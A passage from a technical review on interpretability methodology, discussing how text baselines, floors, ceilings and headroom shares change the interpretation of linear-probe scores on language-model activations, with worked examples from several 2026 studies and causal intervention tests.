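In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) tested whether activations distinguish questions that need knowledge from those that need reasoning. They divided 16 exam subjects evenly between the two types and tested probes only on subjects left out of training. In five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, the probes reached a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the two labels) of 0.78 to 0.81. A text baseline of matched size scored 0.755, and the activation probes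 exceeded it by only 0.017 to 0.070.

To judge these gains, the researchers repeated the analysis for every way of dividing the subjects into two equal groups. Most of these divisions are meaningless, yet in 5% of them activations beat the text by more than a threshold of 0.11 to 0.13, depending on the model. The observed gains are well below that threshold, but any moderate real effect would be too, as the researchers acknowledge.

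With the subjects grouped alphabetically, a probe on one model scored 0.802 when its training data included other questions from the same subjects, and 0.574 when those subjects were left out entirely. The higher score came from recognising subjects, since an alphabetical grouping has no meaning for the probe to find.

### Another model's activations as the baseline

N-gram counts don't capture most of what a competent reader would notice. A more demanding baseline is a probe on the activations of a different language model run on the same text.

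Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 mildly awkward requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model asked for clarification on 42 and usually answered the other 58. A probe on its activations just before it replied predicted whether it would ask for clarification with a balanced accuracy of 0.866. A probe on the activations of a 1B model, which had no part in producing the replies, reached 0.72. The small model's probe therefore achieved about 60% of the large model's probe's improvement over chance (0.5), presumably because ambiguous requests are more likely to prompt clarifying questions and any language model can detect ambiguity.

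The remaining 14 points may reflect the 70B model's own decision, but Jalal-Kamali notes that they may also reflect a better reading of the request, because a larger model can represent the same ambiguity in more detail. Comparing models of similar size reduces this problem.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, from either its own activations or another model's. Across all the questions, the other model's activations usually worked about as well. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a sign that one model knows the answer is usually a sign that the other does too.

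Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. On factual questions, probes on a model's own activations did better than probes on the other model's activations in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. On mathematics questions, they had no advantage. The factual gap may come partly from how these questions were selected. The first model fails whenever the other succeeds, so signs of the other model's success mislead the probe on its activations. That would still mean activations contain something specific to the model that produced them.

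### Descriptions of activations in words

Some newer methods replace the probe with a second language model, called a verbalizer, that describes activations in words. A verbalizer can read text and has learned many facts, so it also needs a strong baseline. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt for an unmodified model, and LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. The tasks included naming a country's currency and an athlete's sport. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the original text and the question, without activations.

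| Average accuracy over six tasks | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method was more accurate than answering from the input text alone. The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations at one layer. Answering from the reconstructed text gave an average accuracy of about 0.64, so a verbalizer could succeed on these tasks just by recovering the input text and using its own knowledge.

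To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained only the target on their biographies. Patchscopes and LIT then both scored zero on every attribute. In a later experiment with 200 invented people, they trained the verbalizer on the biographies as well. Averaging their results over six attributes gives 0.35 for Patchscopes and 0.24 for LIT. When only the verbalizer was trained on the biographies, the averages were 0.37 and 0.27. Training the target made no visible difference, so the verbalizers' answers apparently came from their own training.

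These experiments used 8B models and simple questions, and a better-trained verbalizer might do more. But the results show that accuracy on such questions is evidence that a verbalizer can access a model's internal knowledge only if the verbalizer lacks that knowledge itself.

### How strong should the baseline be?

A baseline that sees only the text could match the probe's score if it were strong enough, because it could run the network on that text. Critics can therefore fairly ask for a baseline stronger than n-grams, while defenders can question the need for one.

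The claims about places show how much the result depends on how the input text is represented. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with fixed word vectors, which are the same in every context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates, about the same as using spelling. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which differ between two places with the same name, did much better. For the entries that had such vectors, they matched the activations of Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and those of Llama-2-7B on year of death. Where the language models still did better, Barenholtz found that the advantage came mostly from choosing the right country or century. None of the representations was good at ordering items within a country or century, which a real map or timeline would require.

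Garg addresses the problem of unlimited readers by restricting what the reader can know. The baseline learns only from the probe's own training examples, so the headroom is what the network adds through knowledge from its training or through computation. Wikipedia vectors break this rule because they bring in outside facts, so they are unsuitable for measuring how much can be predicted from a name. They are still a good test of whether the prediction needs more than fixed associations.

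Garg's rule has a cost. The floor depends on the number of training examples and the choice of predictor, and Garg accepts that a stronger reader could raise every floor. A probe trained on a few hundred names would face a lower floor than one trained on tens of thousands, even if the network and the places were the same. A researcher therefore has to choose the reader to suit the claim:

| Baseline reader | What it knows from outside the probe's training data | What a better probe score is evidence of |
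|---|---|---|
| Counts of characters or words | Nothing | The network adds some knowledge or computation |
| Fixed word or entity vectors | Associations from a large body of text | The network adds more than those associations |
| A much smaller language model | What a small model learns in training | Something that needs a larger or better-trained model |
| A language model of similar size | Roughly as much as the network | Something specific to this network |

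A high text baseline makes a probe score uninformative, but it isn't evidence that the network doesn't represent or use the property. A model that represents its user's age must get it from the conversation, and clearer clues should help both the baseline and the model. A 1B model's activations account for more than half of the probe's success on the 70B model's requests for clarification, yet the direction still affects the 70B model's behaviour. Jalal-Kamali took the direction that separates the two kinds of reply and added it to the activations, which raised the rate of clarifying questions from 40% to 86%. Removing it cut them from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction had little or no effect.

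Researchers can often lower the floor by changing the data. They can train a probe on one dataset and test it on another, which lowers the floor when the wording that helps in one doesn't help in the other, as with the truth probes. They can also choose inputs with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict three labels describing the capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the probes got all three labels right 60% of the time, compared with 36 to 39% for three text baselines, one of which used sentence embeddings from a pretrained model.

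Even with the obvious words removed, the input text can still predict a probe's target. Barenholtz used stories written under instructions never to name the character's emotion, and fixed word vectors still separated each of 12 emotions from the rest with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Transfer tests also have a limit. An n-gram baseline trained on statements about numbers has almost no chance of succeeding on Spanish translations, because the two share so few informative words. Its failure rules out shortcuts in the wording of the training data, but another model with outside knowledge might transfer as well as the probe does. Running the same test on that model's activations would show whether it can.

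## When does correction change a comparison between representations?

Even when a strong text baseline shows that a probe's score means little, the same representation still scores higher when two are compared on the same test. Researchers mostly use probe scores to compare layers, models, datasets or token positions, and a correction affects some of these comparisons more than others.

### The same examples and target

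Suppose that probes on two representations score R₁ and R₂ on the same examples and the same target. Write F for the floor, C for the ceiling and U for the headroom share. Subtracting the floor from both scores leaves their difference unchanged, because

(R₁ − F) − (R₂ − F) = R₁ − R₂

Dividing by the headroom then gives

U₁ − U₂ = (R₁ − R₂) / (C − F)

The headroom is positive, so the representation with the higher raw score also has the higher headroom share. The correction increases the gap between the two representations and the uncertainty in that gap by the same factor, so it doesn't strengthen the evidence for a difference.

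Dimofte and colleagues trained linear probes on the layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, using the same token positions for every layer. Balanced accuracy was 0.818 at layer 17 and 0.800 at layer 15. With a floor of 0.50 and a ceiling of 1, the headroom share would be 0.64 for layer 17 and 0.60 for layer 15. Layer 17 would stay ahead with any other floor and ceiling applied to both layers.

This argument holds only if both representations have the same floor. Selectivity can reverse a ranking, as it did for ELMo's two layers, because each representation has its own control score. Conditional gains can also reverse a ranking, because they depend on how much each representation overlaps with the baseline.

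Averaging over several datasets can also change the order, even if both representations are tested on all of them:

| | Floor | Ceiling | A: score / share | B: score / share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.60 / 0.63 |
| Dataset 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.90 / 0.20 | 0.95 / 0.70 |
| Average | | | 0.80 / 0.48 | 0.78 / 0.66 |

Representation A has the higher average score, but B has the higher average share. Subtracting the floors alone would leave A ahead, since the average floor is the same for both. Dividing by the headroom reverses the order because a point gained on dataset 2 then counts eight times as much as a point gained on dataset 1.

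### Different datasets and targets

When the datasets differ, each has its own floor and ceiling. Garg shows how much this can matter using scGPT, a model of single-cell data. These data record the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. A gene's count varies between cells partly because the cells really differ and partly because of technical noise, which falls as sequencing depth increases. Garg asked whether scGPT's activations contain information about the real variation.

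The probe's target for each gene is

T = log Σ 1 / (1/dᵢ + b)

where *dᵢ* is the sequencing depth for that gene in cell *i* and *b* measures the real variation. This has the same form as log S₁ in the meta-analysis experiment. The floor comes from the depths alone, and the ceiling comes from the depths and the counts. Since nobody knows the true *b* in real data, Garg split the cells of each dataset in half at random. One half provided an estimate of *b* for the target, and the other half provided the inputs to scGPT and to the floor and ceiling predictors. Without this split, the ceiling predictor could simply have recomputed the target.

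| Dataset | Probe R² | Floor | Ceiling | Probe minus floor | Headroom share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10k human | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 20k donors | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 40k lung | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 40k breast | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

There is little evidence that scGPT represents the target better in the 10k human dataset than in the 20k donors dataset, even though its raw score is much higher in the first. Depth alone gives an R² of 0.60 in the 10k human dataset but only 0.13 in the 20k donors dataset. The headroom shares are 57% and 52%, respectively, each with a standard deviation of about three points over five runs.

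The four datasets rank in the same order by share as by raw score, so here dividing by the headroom changes the size of the gaps but not the ranking. Subtracting the floor, however, moves the 10k human dataset from first to third. The shares may all be somewhat low, because Garg compressed scGPT's activations to 64 numbers before probing them but gave the floor and ceiling predictors all their features.

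Correction can also change the order of targets. In Garg's analysis of Llama-2-7B, world places have a higher raw score than the release dates of songs, films and books (0.88 against 0.79) but a lower headroom share (0.70 against 0.75). This reversal is fragile, because uncertainty in the floors alone gives ranges of about 0.68 to 0.71 for places and 0.71 to 0.78 for release dates, and both shares assume a ceiling of 1. If the true ceiling for places were 0.95, their share would be 0.79, again higher than that of release dates.

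### Loud and random token positions

Token positions in the same text are also different examples, and their targets can differ in difficulty. In November 2026, Dimofte and colleagues proposed a way to find, without training any probes, the positions where a probe works best. They used two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as agents in grid mazes. At each step, the model reads the maze as text, reasons in writing, and chooses to move up, down, left or right.

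Their measure, loudness, uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in an intermediate layer would affect the final layer. The lens turns any activation into probabilities for the tokens the model is poised to output. Loudness is the logarithm of the total probability of several hundred tokens related to direction. It indicates that the activation concerns direction, but not which direction. At the selected layer of GPT-OSS-20B, choosing the action with the highest lens probability gave a balanced accuracy of only 0.27, compared with 0.25 for chance.

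To label a position, the researchers cut the reasoning off there, forced the model to answer, and recorded the action it chose. They then compared the loudest positions in each chain of reasoning with the same number of random ones (20 of each for GPT-OSS-20B and 60 of each for Qwen). The table gives the balanced accuracy of linear probes on held-out chains.

| Probe trained on | GPT-OSS-20B: loud / random | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: loud / random |
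|---|---|---|
| Loud positions | 0.800 / 0.609 | 0.503 / 0.320 |
| Random positions | 0.751 / 0.655 | 0.432 / 0.347 |

For GPT-OSS-20B, the same probe scored 0.800 on loud positions and 0.609 on random ones. Part of this 0.191 gap arises because the probe was trained on loud positions. A probe trained on random positions still scores higher on loud ones, but the gap shrinks to 0.096. Small neural network probes show the same pattern.

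To check whether loud positions are simply where the model writes words like "left", the researchers removed every direction word and the two tokens on either side of it (28% of GPT-OSS-20B's tokens and 10% of Qwen's). Accuracy still rose with loudness in both models. Loudness for words about the maze's layout did not predict accuracy on direction, so loud positions aren't just places where everything is easier to decode.

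The researchers also tested whether probes could predict if the goal is to the left or right of the agent, a label that doesn't depend on the model's answer. Chance is 0.50. In GPT-OSS-20B, linear probes scored 0.884 on loud positions and 0.792 on random ones, and the trend again held after they removed direction words. The evidence from Qwen is much weaker because only 40 held-out chains had a usable label, and the goal was on the left in just nine of them.

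#### Could the targets be easier at loud positions?

The study has no baseline that uses the text or the position in the chain, and it doesn't test how often a repeated forced answer stays the same. Loud positions could therefore have a higher floor, a higher ceiling or both.

A higher floor is plausible. Once the direction words are gone, the loudest remaining tokens are mostly coordinates, brackets and arrows, as in "(1,7) -> (2,7)". The researchers point out that two consecutive coordinates imply a move without naming it. A predictor that reads only the last few words might therefore do well there.

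The ceiling could differ if forced answers are more stable at some positions than at others. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) defines stability at a point in a chain as the share of new continuations from there that reach the original final answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced answers after every sentence of a model's reasoning. Qwen3-4B's answers changed in an average of 32% of queries across their tasks, usually early in the chain. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, all the models they tested averaged about three flips per chain, where the answer changed and changed back within a few sentences.

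For those questions, Datta and colleagues recorded the most likely answer instead of sampling one, so the flips aren't sampling noise. But the flips probably occur where two answers are almost equally likely, and where a sampled answer would also be unstable. When the models had to choose a tool, their answers hardly ever changed. Choosing a move in a maze could resemble either case.

Modest differences in ceiling or floor between loud and random positions would be enough to explain the gap. The probe trained on random positions scores 0.751 at loud positions and 0.655 at random ones. With chance as the floor for both and a ceiling of 1 at loud positions, the headroom shares would be equal if the ceiling at random positions were 0.86. If both ceilings are instead 1 and the floor is the accuracy of predicting the answer from text, the shares would be equal if that accuracy were 0.40 at random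 positions and 0.57 at loud ones.

Unstable labels cannot explain the goal-side results. The goal stays on the same side throughout a chain, and the maze in the prompt determines that side, so the ceiling is 1 everywhere. Each chain contributes equally to the loud and random sets, so the label frequencies are the same in both. Easier text could still explain the results, because a passage that gives the coordinates of the agent and the goal reveals the goal's side.

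Taking the same number of positions from every chain also avoids a problem with many comparisons along a chain, which is that only long chains reach the later positions. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained probes to predict how a model's reasoning would turn out, and their average performance fell at later positions. The sample shrank from 1,500 chains at the fourth token to 566 at the 512th, and the remaining questions were harder. Accuracy was nearly constant among questions of similar difficulty, so the fall in average performance is not evidence that the representation got worse.

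A researcher could test whether loud positions contain more information about the decision by training a text predictor on the words up to each position, sampling several forced answers there, and comparing headroom shares instead of raw scores. This test matters for the study's stronger claim that loudness can be used to find activations containing "underlying computation relevant to a signal of interest". It is not needed to find where a monitor will be most accurate, since a correct prediction is useful whatever makes it easy.

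### How errors in the floor and ceiling affect the share

Comparisons between datasets or positions depend on how accurately researchers know each floor and ceiling. Differentiating U = (R − F) / (C − F) shows how far a small error in each term moves the headroom share:

change per unit of error in the ceiling = −(R − F) / (C − F)² = −U / headroom

change per unit of error in the floor = −(C − R) / (C − F)² = −(1 − U) / headroom

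change per unit of error in the probe score = 1 / headroom

When the share is high, an error in the ceiling matters more than an error in the floor, and when it is low, the floor matters more. For a share of 0.60, these formulas give the following effects of an error of 0.01:

| Estimate that is 0.01 too high | Headroom 0.40 | Headroom 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | −0.015 | −0.12 |
| Floor | −0.010 | −0.08 |
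| Probe score | +0.025 | +0.20 |

Errors of this size hardly matter when the headroom is 0.40, but their effect is eight times as large when it is 0.05. At that headroom, the formulas also start to become inaccurate for larger errors. A ceiling that is 0.02 too low would then turn a true share of 0.60 into 1.00.

If the three errors are independent, the standard error of the share is approximately

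√( SE(R)² + U² SE(C)² + (1 − U)² SE(F)² ) / headroom

where SE is the standard error of each estimate. With standard errors of 0.01 throughout, this gives 0.03 for a headroom of 0.40 and 0.25 for a headroom of 0.05. In practice, the same test examples often contribute to all three estimates, so it is safer to resample the examples and recompute the share each time.

A trained predictor usually falls short of the best possible one, so the floor and the ceiling are both likely to be too low. Either error inflates a share between 0 and 1. Two representations tested on the same data are subject to the same errors, so their ranking doesn't change. But the errors usually differ between datasets, which can create or hide a difference when two datasets are compared.

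Garg ran into the small-headroom problem with the probes for user attributes, where the text baseline left a headroom of only 0.02 to 0.08. The headroom shares ranged from −1.17 to 0.27, although every probe scored within about four percentage points of the baseline. Garg therefore compared the raw scores, which is sensible when the headroom is not much larger than the errors in it.

### Differences, ratios and log-loss

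The difference between the probe score and the floor is much less sensitive to this problem. It doesn't need a ceiling, and an error of 0.01 in the floor changes it by only 0.01. But like the conditional gain, it can't exceed the headroom. In the scGPT results, the 10k human dataset has a headroom of 0.38 (calculated from unrounded figures), so even a perfect representation would have a smaller difference there than the 0.44 that scGPT reaches on the 20k donors dataset.

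Whether to use the difference or the ratio depends on the question. The 10k human and 40k breast datasets have differences of 0.21 and 0.20, so scGPT improves prediction over sequencing depth by about the same amount in both. But the ratio, which measures how much of the available information the representation retains, is about twice as high for the 10k human dataset (57%) as for the 40k breast dataset (28%).

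Equal ratios don't guarantee equally good representations. If half of the headroom comes from an easy pattern and half from a difficult one, a representation that captures only the easy pattern has a ratio of 0.50. On another dataset, where the easy pattern makes up 80% of the headroom, the same representation would have a ratio of 0.80. Reporting the floor, ceiling and raw score lets readers calculate both measures, but they would still need results for separate groups of examples to see which patterns a representation captures.

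For labels, log-loss (another name for cross-entropy) is an alternative to accuracy. The headroom share then becomes

(log-loss of the floor predictor − log-loss of the probe) / (log-loss of the floor predictor − lowest possible log-loss)

Log-loss detects improvements in confidence that accuracy misses. But switching from accuracy to log-loss can reverse the order of two representations on the same data, which subtracting a floor or dividing by the headroom can't do. Suppose probe A is right 92% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.99, while probe B is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.90. A is more accurate, but its log-loss is 0.54 bits and B's is 0.47, because log-loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If A gave its answers a probability of 0.92, its log-loss would fall to 0.40 bits and A would beat B on both measures. Researchers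 therefore need to check that a probe's probabilities are well calibrated before they attribute a difference in log-loss to the representation.

### Saturated scores need harder targets

Rescaling can make saturated scores look more different without making them more informative. Suppose two representations score 0.995 and 0.997 on 1,000 test cases, with a floor of 0.95 and a ceiling of 1. Their headroom shares are 0.90 and 0.94, so rescaling widens the gap from 0.002 to 0.04, but the gap still consists of two test cases. If both representations score 1.000, both shares are 1, and no formula applied to the scores can separate them.

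A harder target can separate the representations, as Jiang found after probes for nesting depth had saturated. The sequences "([" and "[(" have the same depth but require different closing brackets next. In a follow-up, Jiang probed for which brackets were open, at positions where the number of open brackets didn't help predict the answer. Among the four-layer networks, probes could identify the most recent open bracket in those trained to track the brackets themselves, but not in those trained only to track depth.

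Probing for the harder target revealed a difference between representations that a depth probe couldn't show. That difference disappeared in pretrained models when Jiang compared them at equal task accuracy, so it may partly reflect how well each network had learned its task.

### Does the network use what the probe finds?

Some researchers consider all of these corrections secondary, because even a perfect probe score doesn't show that a network uses the information. Barez and colleagues note that later layers may never use the property a probe decodes. On this view, only an intervention can show whether the network uses it.

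Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested this on two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. The networks learned to continue sequences of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. Linear probes read the nesting depth, with an R² of 0.71 to 0.89 in networks trained on the harder sequences. The probes also partly read the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, and they identified the most recent open bracket perfectly.

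The researchers then removed the probes' directions from the activations and measured accuracy on bracket pairs at least ten positions apart. Removing the depth direction had no effect in the harder versions. Removing two distance directions from the base network also had no effect, while removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 0.20 on average. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by 0.014. The networks evidently depended on the link between matching brackets, and depth seemed to be a by-product.

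A further test in the same paper complicates this conclusion. Sharma and colleagues removed the probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys, which are vectors the network computes from its activations and uses to determine attention. The share of attention on the matching bracket dropped by 0.78 to 0.89. They conclude that the directions help determine where attention goes, although deleting them from the activations did little harm. They did not report the effect of removing random directions from the queries and keys, so some of the drop may come from removing any 8 to 32 dimensions.

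Jiang gives another reason for caution about negative results, which is that removing a probe's direction often leaves the information intact elsewhere in the activations. In one network trained on parity, a new probe fitted after the removal scored 0.988, compared with 0.987 before. On parity and a similar task, removing one direction reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Jiang then repeatedly removed directions and refitted the probe until it was at or near chance, or until 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. This reduced above-chance accuracy by 78 to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. A researcher who had stopped after one direction would have wrongly concluded that the networks' accuracy didn't depend on the information.

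Causal scores also need a baseline. In Jiang's networks for the bracket-depth task, removing the probe's 100 directions eliminated 70 to 93% of above-chance accuracy, but removing 100 random directions also eliminated 31 to 64%. The raw drop therefore overstates how much the networks depended on the probe's directions in particular.

A probe can rely on much that the network ignores, even if the probe's direction affects behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into features from a sparse autoencoder. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's true-or-false answer changed 10.5% of answers on average over five reruns. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 5.9%, and removing random ones changed 1.0%. A floor and a ceiling can't distinguish these groups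 of features.

Defenders of corrected scores can accept all this and still argue that the corrections show which findings deserve a causal test. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) notes that probing many layers takes far fewer resources than intervening on them. In the bracket experiment, a floor would have been a useful guide. Counting opening and closing brackets predicts depth perfectly, so the floor is 1 and no probe score for depth could show that a network had worked out the nesting structure. The counts don't determine which open bracket came last, so a probe for that target could score above the floor. That target was also the one linked to the attention pattern the networks needed.

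This reply is convincing as a way to set priorities, but a low headroom share doesn't rule out that the network uses the property, as Jalal-Kamali's interventions on clarifying questions illustrate. If a safety decision depends on whether a model uses a property, researchers should test that directly even when the text alone predicts the property well.
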